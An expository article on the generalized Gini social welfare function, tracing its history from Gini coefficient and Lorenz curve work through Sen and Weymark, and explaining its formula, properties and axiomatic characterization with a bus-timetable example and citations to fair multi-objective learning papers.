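# The Generalized Gini Social Welfare Function as a Way to Combine Several Objectives

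## The problem of combining several objectives, and where the function comes from

The generalized Gini social welfare function, or generalized Gini function (GGF), turns a list of scores into a single number. It sorts the scores from worst to best and adds them up with weights that never increase along the order, so a worse score gets at least as much weight as a better one. Economists devised it around 1980 to compare income distributions. Researchers in operations research and machine learning have since adopted it for decisions that have to do well on several objectives at once. Some call it the generalized Gini index (GGI), mostly where the scores are costs and lower is better.

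### Several scores and no obvious winner

Suppose a town council compares timetables for a bus line and scores each one from 0 to 10 on punctuality, cheapness and comfort. The list of a timetable's scores on all three objectives is its score vector. Here are three timetables, with the total and the worst score of each.

| Option | Punctuality | Cheapness | Comfort | Sum | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
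| A | 1 | 10 | 10 | 21 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 8 | 19 | 4 |

Some options can be compared without deciding which objective matters more. One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, Option C dominates a timetable with scores (4, 6, 8), so a council that cares only about these three objectives has no reason to choose that timetable. An option is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative dominates it.

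Dominance seldom settles a choice, though. It ranks no pair among A, B and C. A is the least punctual of the three but beats both others on everything else, while C is one point behind B on punctuality and ahead on the other two objectives. Dominance becomes rarer as objectives are added. If the scores were independent random draws without ties, the chance that one of two options dominates the other would be 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ for n objectives, or 1 in 4 for three and 1 in 512 for ten. Real objectives are not independent, so these figures are only a guide. Dominance is more common when objectives rise together and rarer when they conflict. Once the council has removed every dominated option, dominance cannot rank any of the pairs that remain.

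An aggregation function assigns one number to each score vector, so any two options can be ranked or declared tied by comparing their numbers. Economists call it a social welfare function when the scores measure how well off people are. Machine learning researchers also use the term. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses it for a function that reduces the expected utilities of many linked decision processes to one number. Every aggregation function fixes how large a gain on one objective makes up for a given loss on another, and dominance offers almost no guidance on how to set that trade-off.

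The most familiar choice is the plain sum, which ranks A first because its two scores of 10 outweigh its score of 1. A timetable with scores (7, 7, 7) would have the same sum. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* makes the same objection to the plain average, since maximizing it can leave some components badly off for the sake of the total. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a plain sum respects dominance and treats all objectives alike but generally fails on equity, and uses the GGF for that reason.

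Maximin, at the other extreme, ranks options only by their worst score. *An Efficient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Fair Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2018) presents it as a simple way to model fairness, and the machine learning literature usually credits it to the political philosopher John Rawls. Maximin ranks B first, although B's worst score is only one point higher than C's and B scores two points lower on cheapness and three lower on comfort. No improvement in C's other two scores could put it ahead of B, which beats even (4, 10, 10). Maximin also ranks B level with (5, 10, 10), even though that option dominates B.

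The two rules rank the options in opposite orders, with C second in both. The scores don't prove that C is the right choice, but someone who would choose it needs a rule that gives the worst score extra weight without giving it all the weight. The GGF with suitable weights is such a rule.

### The Gini coefficient

The function takes its name from the Gini coefficient. *Distributional Comparisons Using the Gini Inequality Measure* (Creedy, 2021) describes the coefficient as the most widely used summary of income inequality in official statistics. It is the average income gap across all pairs of people, divided by twice the mean income. It is 0 when all incomes are equal and close to 1 when one person in a large population has everything. The coefficient can also be calculated from the Lorenz curve, which the American Max Lorenz published in 1905. The curve plots the share of total income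 that the poorest tenth, fifth, third and so on of the population receive. Under perfect equality it is a straight diagonal, and the Gini coefficient is twice the area between that diagonal and the actual curve.

Accounts of the coefficient's origin give different dates because it was developed in stages. Pellegrino (2024), in *The Gini coefficient*, credits the Italian statistician Corrado Gini with proposing the average gap between pairs of values as a measure of variability in 1912 and a "concentration ratio" in 1914. Pellegrino credits Gaetano Pietra with working out the exact link to the Lorenz curve in 1915, and with it the formula used today. Ceriani and Verme (2012), in *The origins of the Gini index*, date the index to Gini's 1912 book and count 13 formulations of it there.

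The Gini coefficients of the bus timetables are about 0.29 for A, 0.14 for C and 0 for B, if each score also forms a pair with itself, as in the usual formula. But the coefficient is useless on its own for choosing among options, because dividing by the mean removes all information about how high the scores are. A timetable with scores (1, 1, 1) also gets 0, the best possible value. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) adds a more basic objection from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that equality and fairness are different concepts, so a measure of equality is at best a stand-in for a measure of fairness.

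### From measuring inequality to judging welfare

The solution was to treat an inequality measure as one part of a judgment about welfare. The British economist Hugh Dalton took the first step in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (1920), where he compared uneven incomes with uneven rainfall. A farmer minds uneven rain because it reduces the crop, and Dalton argued that economists should mind uneven incomes for a similar reason, because they reduce welfare. If each extra pound adds less to a person's welfare the richer that person is, and people are otherwise alike, then an equal division of income yields the most total welfare. The ratio of that maximum to actual welfare is then a measure of inequality.

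Dalton admitted that nobody knew the precise relation between income and welfare, so he relied on tests that any sensible measure of inequality should pass. The first was the transfer principle, under which moving income from a richer to a poorer person, without reversing their order, reduces inequality. Gini's average gap passed this test, but the mean deviation, which averages distances from the mean, failed because it stays the same when the state taxes people just below the mean to pay pensions to the poor. Gini replied in 1921. According to Pellegrino, he thanked Dalton for introducing the Italian work to economists abroad but held that its methods were not comparable to Dalton's.

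Dalton's approach then went almost unnoticed for half a century, until a 1970 paper by the economist Anthony Atkinson revived it. Atkinson asked what income, if everyone received it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. His measure of inequality is the fraction by which that income falls below the mean. Conversely, given an inequality measure of this form, multiplying the mean income by one minus the measure gives a number that rises when the mean is higher or incomes are more evenly spread. As Creedy recounts, economists began to ask which value judgments were implicit in the Gini coefficient.

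Amartya Sen's answer in 1973 was to judge every pair of people by the income of its poorer member and average the results. This average equals the mean income times one minus the Gini coefficient. For example, two people with incomes of 2 and 10 form four pairs, if order counts and each person is also paired with himself. The poorer incomes in these pairs are 2, 2, 2 and 10, which average 4. The mean income is 6 and the Gini coefficient is one third, so the formula also gives 6 × (1 − 1/3) = 4. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* calls this average the "Sen mean" and interprets the Gini coefficient as the percentage by which the Sen mean falls below the ordinary mean.

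Sen's pairs also give each income a weight. In the two-person case, the lower income sets the value of three of the four pairs, so its weight is 3/4 and the higher income's is 1/4. With three people there are nine pairs, and the weights from poorest to richest are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. A measure that began as an area on a diagram is thus equivalent to a weighted sum of sorted incomes, with weights that depend only on rank.

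There is some reason to question that last feature. Creedy shows that, among three people, taking a dollar from the richest and giving 20 cents to the poorest leaves welfare unchanged. This holds whether the richest person has slightly more than the others or a thousand times more, as long as the order stays the same. Anyone who thinks the size of the gap should matter does not share the judgment behind the Gini coefficient, and Creedy remarks that public debates about Gini figures almost never mention this.

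Sen's use of pairs is one choice among many. Pietro Muliere and Marco Scarsini showed in 1989 that the same method works with larger groups, judging every group of three, four or more by its poorest member and averaging over all the groups. For three people, groups of three give weights of 19/27, 7/27 and 1/27. As the groups grow, the weight on the poorest person approaches 1, so the limit is maximin. Donaldson and Weymark had already introduced this family of measures in *A single-parameter generalization of the Gini indices of inequality* (1980), with one adjustable number for the strength of the aversion to inequality.

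*Inequality aversion and the extended Gini* (Tibiletti and Subramanian, 2014) uses an example to show the purpose of the adjustable parameter. Five people have incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. One reform moves 5 units from the richest person to the second richest, and another moves 5 units from the third poorest to the second poorest. Both reforms lower the ordinary Gini coefficient by the same amount. In the paper's variant of the family, which differs slightly from Donaldson and Weymark's, raising the parameter by just one step makes the reform among the poorer pair count for more.

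Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, dropped the single parameter and allowed any weights that do not increase from the worst-off to the best-off. Later writers cite this version as the GGF. It was published after Donaldson and Weymark's one-parameter family but written before it. Donaldson and Weymark credited their family to Weymark's 1979 discussion paper, which was published in 1981.

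### The same construction in decision theory

Ronald Yager, an American researcher in fuzzy logic, arrived at weighting scores by rank from a different problem. Yager (1988), in *On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking*, wanted to combine criteria in a way that falls between requiring an option to satisfy all of them and requiring it to satisfy at least one. With numerical scores, the first requirement corresponds to the minimum and the second to the maximum. Yager's operator, the ordered weighted average (OWA), sorts the scores and weights each one by its position. Putting all the weight on the worst score gives the minimum, putting it all on the best gives the maximum, and equal weights give the ordinary mean. A large literature followed, and Emrouznejad and Marra, in *Ordered Weighted Averaging Operators 1988–2014*, traced its growth through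 citations.

Yager did not restrict the direction of the weights, so an OWA may favour the best scores, or the middle ones, as the median does. The GGF is an OWA whose weights do not increase from the worst score to the best. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces it as an OWA with a background in the economics of inequality. OWA papers commonly sort scores from best to worst, so the same weights appear there in reverse order.

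### People or criteria

Because the function has two origins, the components of a score vector can be interpreted in two ways, which give different reasons for accepting the same calculation. In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the components represent users of a system, and the aim is to distribute utility among them in a balanced way. In *Multi-objective Bandits* (2017), they represent the objectives of a single decision-maker, and a transfer raises a lower-valued objective at the expense of a higher-valued one.

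Suppose that the three numbers for each timetable are the benefits to three villages along the bus line. Option A leaves the first village with almost no service. Its residents can complain, and their complaint would be just as good if the villages traded places, which is a reason to attach weights to ranks rather than to particular villages. Now let the numbers stand for punctuality, cheapness and comfort again. A score of 1 on punctuality isn't unfair to punctuality, so the case for balance must rest on something else, perhaps the thought that one very weak point spoils the whole service, or the council's inability to decide which objective matters most. Sorting also presupposes that a 4 on punctuality is worse than a 7 on cheapness in some meaningful sense. Unlike incomes, which share a currency, scores on different criteria are comparable only if someone has made them so.

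Welfare economists have studied cases with both kinds of component, such as when each person has an income, a state of health and a level of education. *Multidimensional generalized Gini indices* (Gajdos and Weymark, 2005) extends the axioms for the GGF to such cases. Given a separability assumption, its method first applies the GGF across people within each attribute, then combines the attributes with a second function. The first step therefore sorts people's levels of the same attribute, and never ranks one person's health against another's income. Much of the machine learning work sorts the criteria themselves, for which Yager is a closer precedent.

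## How the function sorts and weights the scores

### The formula

Take an option with n scores and write them from worst to best as s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ. Then choose rank weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0. The GGF of the option is

GGF = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

The weights apply to positions in the sorted list, so an objective's weight can differ from one option to the next. Punctuality gets the largest weight in timetable A, where it is the worst score, but would get the smallest in a timetable with scores (9, 3, 6), where it is the best.

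With weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the three bus timetables come out as follows.

| Option | Sorted scores | Calculation | GGF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 10 | (4·1 + 2·10 + 1·10)/7 | 34/7 ≈ 4.86 |
| B | 5, 5, 5 | (4·5 + 2·5 + 1·5)/7 | 35/7 = 5 |
| C | 4, 7, 8 | (4·4 + 2·7 + 1·8)/7 | 38/7 ≈ 5.43 |

C wins, where the plain sum put A first and maximin put B first.

Papers differ in what they require of the weights. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* and *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* require positive weights that strictly decrease and sum to 1. Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, instead set the first weight to 1. Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, do not fix the total, so setting every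 weight to 1 gives the plain sum. The total is a matter of convenience, since multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change the ranking of outcomes. Whether the weights are positive and strictly decreasing matters more, because an improvement at a rank with zero weight does not change the function's value, and neither does a transfer between two ranks with equal weights.

When the weights sum to 1, an option with the same score on every objective has that score as its GGF. C is therefore as good as a timetable that scores about 5.43 on every objective. C's mean score is about 6.33, and the difference of 0.90 is how much the council would give up per objective to get perfect balance. The difference is 2.14 for A and 0 for B. In *Welfare functions and inequality indices in the binomial decomposition of OWA functions*, Bortot, Marques Pereira and Nguyen interpret the same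 difference for incomes as the amount per head that society could save by distributing incomes equally, with no loss of welfare.

For costs, the worst component is the largest, so the components are sorted from largest to smallest, and the best option has the lowest result. Subtracting each bus score from 10 turns it into a shortfall, which is a cost. The shortfalls are (9, 0, 0) for A, (5, 5, 5) for B and (6, 3, 2) for C. The same weights then give 36/7, 35/7 and 32/7, so C is still best, and each figure is 10 minus the option's GGF. In general, the cost version is the GGF of the negated costs with its sign reversed. If the costs were mistakenly sorted from smallest to largest, A would get 9/7, the lowest figure of the three, and the most lopsided timetable would be chosen.

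### The smallest of many weighted sums

Suppose the council has agreed on weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 but not on which objective gets which. There are six ways to assign them, and each gives an ordinary weighted sum. For C the six totals are 38/7, 39/7, 44/7, 47/7, 48/7 and 50/7, and the GGF is the smallest of these, 38/7.

The GGF gives the lowest total of any assignment of the weights to the scores, which can be shown by swapping weights. For two scores a < b and two weights p ≥ q, putting the larger weight on the larger score contributes pb + qa. Swapping the weights gives pa + qb, which is lower by (p − q)(b − a), or equal if the weights are equal. Repeated swaps end with the largest weight on the worst score, the next largest on the second worst, and so on, which is the GGF. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* writes the function in this form, as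 a minimum over all reorderings of the weights. Ten objectives have 3,628,800 reorderings, but sorting finds the smallest total without trying them all.

This gives a council that cannot agree on priorities a reason to use the GGF, because an option's weighted total is at least its GGF value whichever assignment of weights is right. The argument works better when the scores measure criteria than when they measure benefits to people. If the three scores are benefits to three villages, nobody supposes that any assignment of unequal weights to named villages is correct.

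It also follows that the GGF is concave, so averaging two options' scores gives a GGF at least as high as the average of their GGFs. Under any one assignment of weights, the weighted sum of the averaged scores is the average of the two options' weighted sums, each of which is at least that option's GGF. Take A and a timetable with scores (10, 1, 10), which is expensive instead of unpunctual. Each has a GGF of 34/7, but the average of their scores, (5.5, 5.5, 10), has a GGF of 43/7. Concavity depends on the order of the weights. If the largest weight went to the best score, with weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 from worst to best, the two timetables would get 61/7 each and their average only 56.5/7.

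Pardeshi and colleagues, who study how to distribute scarce resources repeatedly while learning who benefits from them, rely on the function's concavity to compute the best allocation. When a concave function is maximized over a convex set of options, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members, any local maximum is also a global one. The cost version takes the largest weighted sum over all reorderings instead of the smallest, and it is convex. *Multi-objective Bandits* uses this convexity in the same way for minimization.

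The GGF is also piecewise linear. As long as the order of the scores stays the same, it is a single weighted sum with fixed rates of exchange. In C, one point of punctuality is worth two of cheapness or four of comfort. These rates hold until punctuality rises to equal cheapness, when the two swap weights. The rates change abruptly at that point, but the value does not jump, because equal scores contribute the same amount whichever gets the larger weight. With two objectives and weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the options worth exactly 4 include (2, 8), (3, 6), (4, 4), (6, 3) and (8, 2), which lie on two straight lines that meet in a corner at (4, 4). The function has no derivative at such corners, so Do and Usunier smooth it before optimizing it.

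The GGF has no jumps, so small errors in the scores have small effects. Pardeshi and colleagues show that if no score changes by more than some amount, the GGF changes by at most that amount times the sum of the weights. A council that misjudges each score by up to half a point therefore misjudges the GGF by up to half a point. That could still reverse the choice between B and C, since C leads by only 3/7.

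### A weighted sum of cumulated sums

The cumulated sums of an option are its worst score, the sum of its worst two, the sum of its worst three and so on. Call them L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ. Each sorted score is the difference between two neighbouring sums, so sₖ = Lₖ − Lₖ₋₁, with L₀ = 0. Substituting this into the formula and collecting terms gives

GGF = (w₁ − w₂)L₁ + (w₂ − w₃)L₂ + … + (wₙ₋₁ − wₙ)Lₙ₋₁ + wₙLₙ.

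Each cumulated sum is thus weighted by its rank weight minus the next one, and the last sum is weighted by the last rank weight itself. For rank weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the weights on the sums are 2/7, 1/7 and 1/7. For C, the formula gives (2·4 + 1·11 + 1·19)/7 = 38/7, as before.

| Option | Worst score | Worst two | All three | GGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 11 | 21 | 34/7 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 15 | 35/7 |
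| C | 4 | 11 | 19 | 38/7 |

The rank weights never increase, so no drop can be negative. If each of an option's cumulated sums is at least as high as another option's, its GGF is therefore at least as high too, whatever the rank weights. The cumulated sums are the points of the generalized Lorenz curve, which plots running totals where the ordinary Lorenz curve plots shares. Do and Usunier treat each point of the curve as an objective to maximize, and each GGF as one way to weight those objectives. None of the three timetables is at least as good as another in every column, so every pairwise comparison depends on the weights. For example, the worst two scores have the same sum in C and A, but C has the higher worst score and A has the higher total.

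Dividing each cumulated sum by the number of scores in it gives another way to interpret the weights. The GGF is then a weighted average of the worst score, the mean of the worst two and the mean of all three, with weights 2/7, 2/7 and 3/7. The plain mean therefore has the largest weight, even though the weights on the sorted scores halve at each rank.

For costs, the sums must run over the largest components. *Multi-objective Bandits* defines them over the smallest, which does not match its own sorted formula. For A's shortfalls of 9, 0 and 0, the sums of the smallest components are 0, 0 and 9, which give 9/7, whereas the sums of the largest are 9, 9 and 9, which give the correct 36/7. The paper's linear program uses the largest components, so the error does not affect the method.

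### The link to the Gini coefficient

Sen's average over pairs, which equals the mean times one minus the Gini coefficient, is the GGF with these Gini weights:

wᵢ = (2(n − i) + 1)/n².

The formula comes from counting how many of the n² pairs take their value from the i-th worst score. These pairs match that score with one of the n − i better scores, in either order, or with itself, so there are 2(n − i) + 1 of them.

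The lower of two scores is also their midpoint minus half the gap between them. Averaged over all pairs, the midpoints give the mean. The half-gaps give what Han, Wang and Wu (2025), in *Higher-order Gini indices*, call the Gini deviation, and the Gini coefficient is this deviation divided by the mean. Therefore

GGF with Gini weights = mean − Gini deviation = mean × (1 − Gini coefficient).

For A the mean is 7. Four of the nine pairs have a gap of 9 and the rest have none, so the average gap is 4, the deviation is half that, or 2, and the coefficient is 2/7. The product is 7 × (1 − 2/7) = 5. The sorted formula also gives (5·1 + 3·10 + 1·10)/9 = 5. *The Social Welfare Implications of the Zenga Index* (2020) describes this quantity as twice the area under the generalized Lorenz curve, here with the running totals divided by n.

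B also gets 5, so these weights rank A and B equally, while C has the highest value at 49/9, or about 5.44. Moving from B to A raises both the mean and the Gini deviation by 2, and the two changes cancel out. *Evaluating the Impact of Regulatory Policies on Social Welfare in Difference-in-Difference Settings* (2023) similarly splits a policy's effect on welfare into an effect on the mean and an effect on inequality.

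Minimizing the Gini coefficient alone can penalize an improvement that harms no one. Two villages with benefits of (1, 1) have a coefficient of 0. If the first village's benefit rises to 2, the coefficient rises to 1/6, even though the second village loses nothing. A planner who looked only at the coefficient would refuse the improvement, or reverse it by discarding the extra unit. Doing so can never increase the GGF, because raising a score never lowers any of the weighted sums described above, and therefore never lowers the smallest of them. In this example, the improvement raises the GGF from 1 to 1 + w₂, which is 1.25 with Gini weights.

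Do and Usunier note that minimizing the Gini coefficient does not always produce Pareto-optimal results, but does when the total is fixed. In their model of a recommender system, total item exposure is constant, so minimizing the Gini coefficient of exposure is equivalent to maximizing the associated GGF.

Their formula for the coefficient has the wrong constants, however. It uses weights proportional to n, n − 1, …, 1, for which the correct relation is

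Gini coefficient = (n + 1)/n − 2(ns₁ + (n − 1)s₂ + … + sₙ)/(n × total).

They have 1 instead of (n + 1)/n, which would give two equal scores a Gini coefficient of −1/2, and their pairwise version lacks a factor of ½. Neither error changes which recommendations are best when total exposure is constant. When the total varies, the choice between the two sets of weights matters. For three objectives, weights in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 are closer to equal than the Gini weights, which are in the ratio 5 : 3 : 1, and they put A ahead of B by 5.5 to 5.

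When costs are sorted from largest to smallest, the Gini weights give the mean times one plus the Gini coefficient, because unevenness makes a list of costs worse. A's shortfalls have a mean of 3 and a coefficient of 2/3, so the result is 3 × (1 + 2/3) = 5. Dividing this result by the mean and subtracting 1 gives back the coefficient. *Multi-objective Bandits* instead subtracts the quotient from 1, which would make the coefficient negative.

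Bortot and colleagues show that leaving out the pairs in which a score is compared with itself also changes the function, multiplying the inequality term by n/(n − 1) and giving the best score no weight. The weights for three scores become 2/3, 1/3 and 0. A then gets 4, and would still get 4 if its comfort score were 1,000.

### One parameter, from the mean to maximin

Choosing every weight separately is awkward when there are many components. The single-parameter family of Donaldson and Weymark replaces that choice with one number, r ≥ 1:

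wᵢ = [(n − i + 1)ʳ − (n − i)ʳ]/nʳ.

*Measuring economic inequality and risk* (2015) traces the family to Atkinson's criticism in 1970 that the Gini coefficient could not take different social preferences into account. Setting r = 1 gives equal weights, and so the mean, while r = 2 gives the Gini weights. As r grows, the function approaches maximin. When r is a whole number, it is the size of the groups in Muliere and Scarsini's method, so the result is the average minimum of r scores drawn at random with replacement. The probability that every draw has rank i or better is (n − i + 1)ʳ/nʳ, and subtracting the same probability for rank i + 1 gives the chance that the worst draw has exactly rank i.

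| r | Weights, worst to best | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 7.00 | 5.00 | 6.33 |
| 2 | 5/9, 3/9, 1/9 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.44 |
| 3 | 19/27, 7/27, 1/27 | 3.67 | 5.00 | 4.93 |
| 10 | 0.983, 0.017, 0.00002 | 1.16 | 5.00 | 4.05 |

The parameter r does not have to be a whole number. A ranks first for r up to about 1.57, C from there to about 2.82, and B above that.

Donaldson and Weymark's formula follows from two conditions, which Araar and Duclos (2001) set out in *An Atkinson-Gini Family of Social Evaluation Functions*. The relative weights, counted from the best-off person, must not depend on the size of the population, and adding an exact copy of the whole population must leave the value unchanged.

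The weights 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 come from the series 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so they can meet the first condition, but they fail the second. Copying A's scores gives (1, 1, 10, 10, 10, 10), for which the halving weights are 32/63, 16/63, 8/63, 4/63, 2/63 and 1/63. The value falls from 4.86 to 3.14, although the only change is that each village is counted twice. With Gini weights it stays at 5. This is a strong argument for the family when the components are people and someone wants to compare towns of different sizes. The argument is much weaker for a fixed list of criteria, such as punctuality, cheapness and comfort, because nobody needs to duplicate them.

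Weymark's general function allows weights outside the family, and these cannot always be ranked by how averse they are to inequality. Bortot and colleagues compare two sets of weights by their running totals, added from the worst rank upwards. One set gives a value no higher than the other's for every possible list of scores exactly when its running totals are at least as large at every step. Within the single-parameter family, the running totals grow with r, so a higher r never raises the value. The halving weights have running totals of 0.571 and 0.857 after one and two ranks, against 0.556 and 0.889 for the Gini weights, so neither set always gives the lower value. A has a lower value under the halving weights, but (1, 1, 10) has a value of 16/7 under them and only 2 under the Gini weights.

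Every GGF whose weights sum to 1 gives a value between the worst score and the mean. As each weight becomes much larger than the next, the GGF approaches leximin.

In a large population, the single-parameter weight on a person who is better off than a fraction p of the others is r(1 − p)ʳ⁻¹, relative to an average weight of 1, so raising r concentrates the weight on the worst off. Han and colleagues generalize the Gini coefficient to respond to both ends of the distribution. They take the expected gap between the highest and lowest of m random draws and divide it by m times the mean. The mean times one minus this coefficient is again a GGF, with weights of 1 − pᵐ⁻¹ + (1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹. For m = 10, the weight starts at 2 for the poorest person, quickly falls to about 1, stays there for most of the population and drops to 0 at the very top. By the ordinary coefficient, wealth inequality in China has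 been similar to that in Canada and Britain since 2010. With ten draws, the coefficient is higher for China than for either, in line with the larger share of wealth that its richest 1% and 10% hold.

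## The axioms that single the function out

Weymark proved that anyone who accepts a short list of conditions has to rank options by some GGF. This is a better argument for the GGF than its ranking timetable C first, because many other rules also lie between the plain sum and maximin. Anyone who dislikes the result can check which condition leads to it.

### Weymark's theorem

The conditions, or axioms, concern a ranking of all score vectors with the same number of components.

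1. The ranking is complete and transitive. It compares any two vectors, with ties allowed, and its comparisons never run in a circle.
2. It is continuous, so an arbitrarily small change in the scores cannot reverse a strict preference.
3. It is anonymous. Rearranging a vector's scores among its components makes the vector neither better nor worse.
4. It is monotonic. Raising some scores and lowering none never makes a vector worse, and raising all of them makes it better.
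5. It satisfies the transfer principle. Taking an amount from a higher score and adding it to a lower one, without reversing their order, never makes a vector worse.
6. It satisfies restricted independence. Take vectors x, y and z whose components all have the same order from worst to best. Then x ranks at least as high as y exactly when x + z ranks at least as high as y + z.

A ranking satisfies all six axioms if and only if it is the ranking of some GGF whose rank weights are non-negative, never increase and are not all zero. Stricter axioms restrict the weights further. If raising any single score must make a vector better, every weight is positive, and if every transfer must make it better, the weights strictly decrease. The axioms do not determine how fast the weights decrease.

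The sixth axiom, which Weymark called weak independence of income source, is the unfamiliar one. For example, suppose two policies lead to different wages for the same people, who also receive pensions that neither policy affects. If the order of people from poorest to richest is the same for wages under both policies and for pensions, counting the pensions should not change which policy is better.

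The restriction to a common order is essential. With rank weights in the ratio 2 : 1, the vectors (2, 8) and (4, 4) tie at 12. Adding (0, 6) to both gives (2, 14) and (4, 10), which tie at 18. But adding (6, 0) gives (8, 8), worth 24, and (10, 4), worth 18, because the extra points remove the imbalance in the first vector and create one in the second. An unrestricted axiom would not let the function respond to these changes in balance. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (D'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) shows that unrestricted independence, together with continuity and strict monotonicity, leaves only sums with a fixed weight for each component. Anonymity then makes those weights equal, which gives the plain sum.

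### From the axioms to the formula

The proof starts with vectors whose components are all in the same order. Among these, restricted independence makes the ranking of two vectors depend only on their difference. For example, (4, 7, 8) − (5, 5, 5) and (6, 10, 12) − (7, 8, 9) both equal (−1, 2, 3). Adding (7, 8, 9) to both vectors in the first pair gives (11, 15, 17) and (12, 13, 14), and so does adding (5, 5, 5) to both vectors in the second pair. Neither addition can change a ranking, so (4, 7, 8) ranks above (5, 5, 5) exactly when (6, 10, 12) ranks above (7, 8, 9).

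We call a difference favourable if adding it to a vector gives a vector at least as good. The sum of two favourable differences is favourable, since the changes can be made one after the other. Any positive multiple of a favourable difference is also favourable. Whole multiples follow from repeating the change. Fractions follow because a change that made the vector worse at each step could not be favourable in total, and continuity covers the remaining multiples. By completeness, any difference is favourable or its opposite is.

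A closed set with these properties is either the whole space, which monotonicity excludes, or a half-space, which consists of all differences d with

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ ≥ 0

for some fixed numbers w₁, …, wₙ. Within one sort order, the ranking is therefore that of a weighted sum, and monotonicity prevents negative weights.

Anonymity extends this rule to vectors in any other order, because every vector ties with its sorted version. Moving an amount t from rank j to a worse rank i changes the sum by (wᵢ − wⱼ)t. The transfer principle doesn't allow this change to be negative, so wᵢ must be at least as large as wⱼ. With weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, moving one point from comfort to punctuality turns C into (5, 7, 7) and raises its GGF from 38/7 to 41/7.

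### What each axiom excludes

No axiom on the list is redundant. The table gives, for each one, a rule that fails it and satisfies the others.

| Axiom | Rule that fails only this axiom | Example of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | One option ranks above another only if all its cumulated sums are at least as high | Timetables A, B and C remain unranked |
| Continuity | Leximin | (4, 10) beats (4, 6), but (3.99, 10) loses to it |
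| Anonymity | Weights of 3/4 and 1/4 when punctuality is worse than cheapness, 2/3 and 1/3 when cheapness is worse | (2, 8) gets 3.5 and (8, 2) gets 4 |
| Monotonicity | The lower the Gini deviation, the better | (5, 5) ties with (1, 1) |
| Transfer principle | The higher the best score, the better | (1, 9) beats (5, 5) |
| Restricted independence | The sum of the scores' square roots | (1, 9) ties with (4, 4), but (11, 19) beats (14, 14) |

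Leximin is maximin with ties broken by the second-worst score, then the third-worst, and so on. Dropping continuity also admits rules other than leximin. In *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality and Poverty?*, Sakamoto (2021) describes a family of rules that divide the ranks into groups and compare the weighted sums of the scores in the first group, turning to the next group only to break a tie. The GGF and leximin are the two extremes of this family: the GGF puts all the ranks in one group, and leximin puts each rank in its own.

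Monotonicity limits how strongly a rule of this kind can favour equality. Subtracting the Gini deviation from the mean once gives the Gini weights. Subtracting it twice gives three components weights of 7/9, 3/9 and −1/9, from worst to best, so improving the best score would lower the total. Some people may accept that. Balasubramanian (2014), in *On weighted utilitarianism and an application*, doubts that a society necessarily improves when one person receives a huge income and everyone else stays as poor as before. This doubt is weaker if the scores measure well-being and already include any harm the gap does to the others.

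### Two other characterizations

The economist Udo Ebert derived the same function in 1988 by splitting restricted independence into two conditions. Under the first, rank-separability, if two sorted vectors have the same score at some rank, changing that shared score equally in both does not affect how the vectors compare, as long as both stay sorted. Under the second, invariance to common changes of scale, adding the same constant to every score in both vectors, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, does not affect how they compare. With continuity, anonymity and strict monotonicity, these two conditions give a weighted sum of sorted scores, and the transfer principle again puts the weights in descending order.

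Ebert's version makes it easier to see where the straight-line form comes from. D'Aspremont and Gevers combine his results for three or more components. If the ranking only has to stay the same when a constant is added to every score, a rule that applies rank weights to exponentials of the scores is also possible. If it only has to stay the same when every score is multiplied by a positive constant, and all scores are positive, the alternatives include rank-weighted sums of powers of the scores. Only the GGF meets both conditions. Someone who thinks zero marks a real threshold, such as destitution, therefore has a reason to reject the second condition and with it the theorem.

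Balasubramanian gives a short proof of Ebert's result. Under rank-separability, a theorem by Gérard Debreu allows welfare to be represented as a sum of increasing functions, one for each rank. Invariance then implies that each function's value at any point is the average of its values at two points equally far to either side, and that such points exist arbitrarily close to it. A continuous function with this property is a straight line. Balasubramanian calls rank-separability "rather bizarre and unsatisfying", however, because it makes little moral sense without the full separability it comes from. Balasubramanian also finds the transfer principle too convenient, because it requires a planner who may have no interest in totals to judge changes that hold the total fixed.

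That complaint applies less to Ben-Porath and Gilboa (1994). *Linear Measures, the Gini Index, and the Income-Equality Trade-off* starts from distributions of a fixed total income, and its axioms lead to inequality measures that are linear in the sorted incomes. Extending the axioms to distributions with different totals gives evaluation functions that are also linear in the sorted incomes. Weymark (1995) reproved the fixed-total theorem in *An alternative proof of Ben Porath and Gilboa's generalized Gini characterization theorem*.

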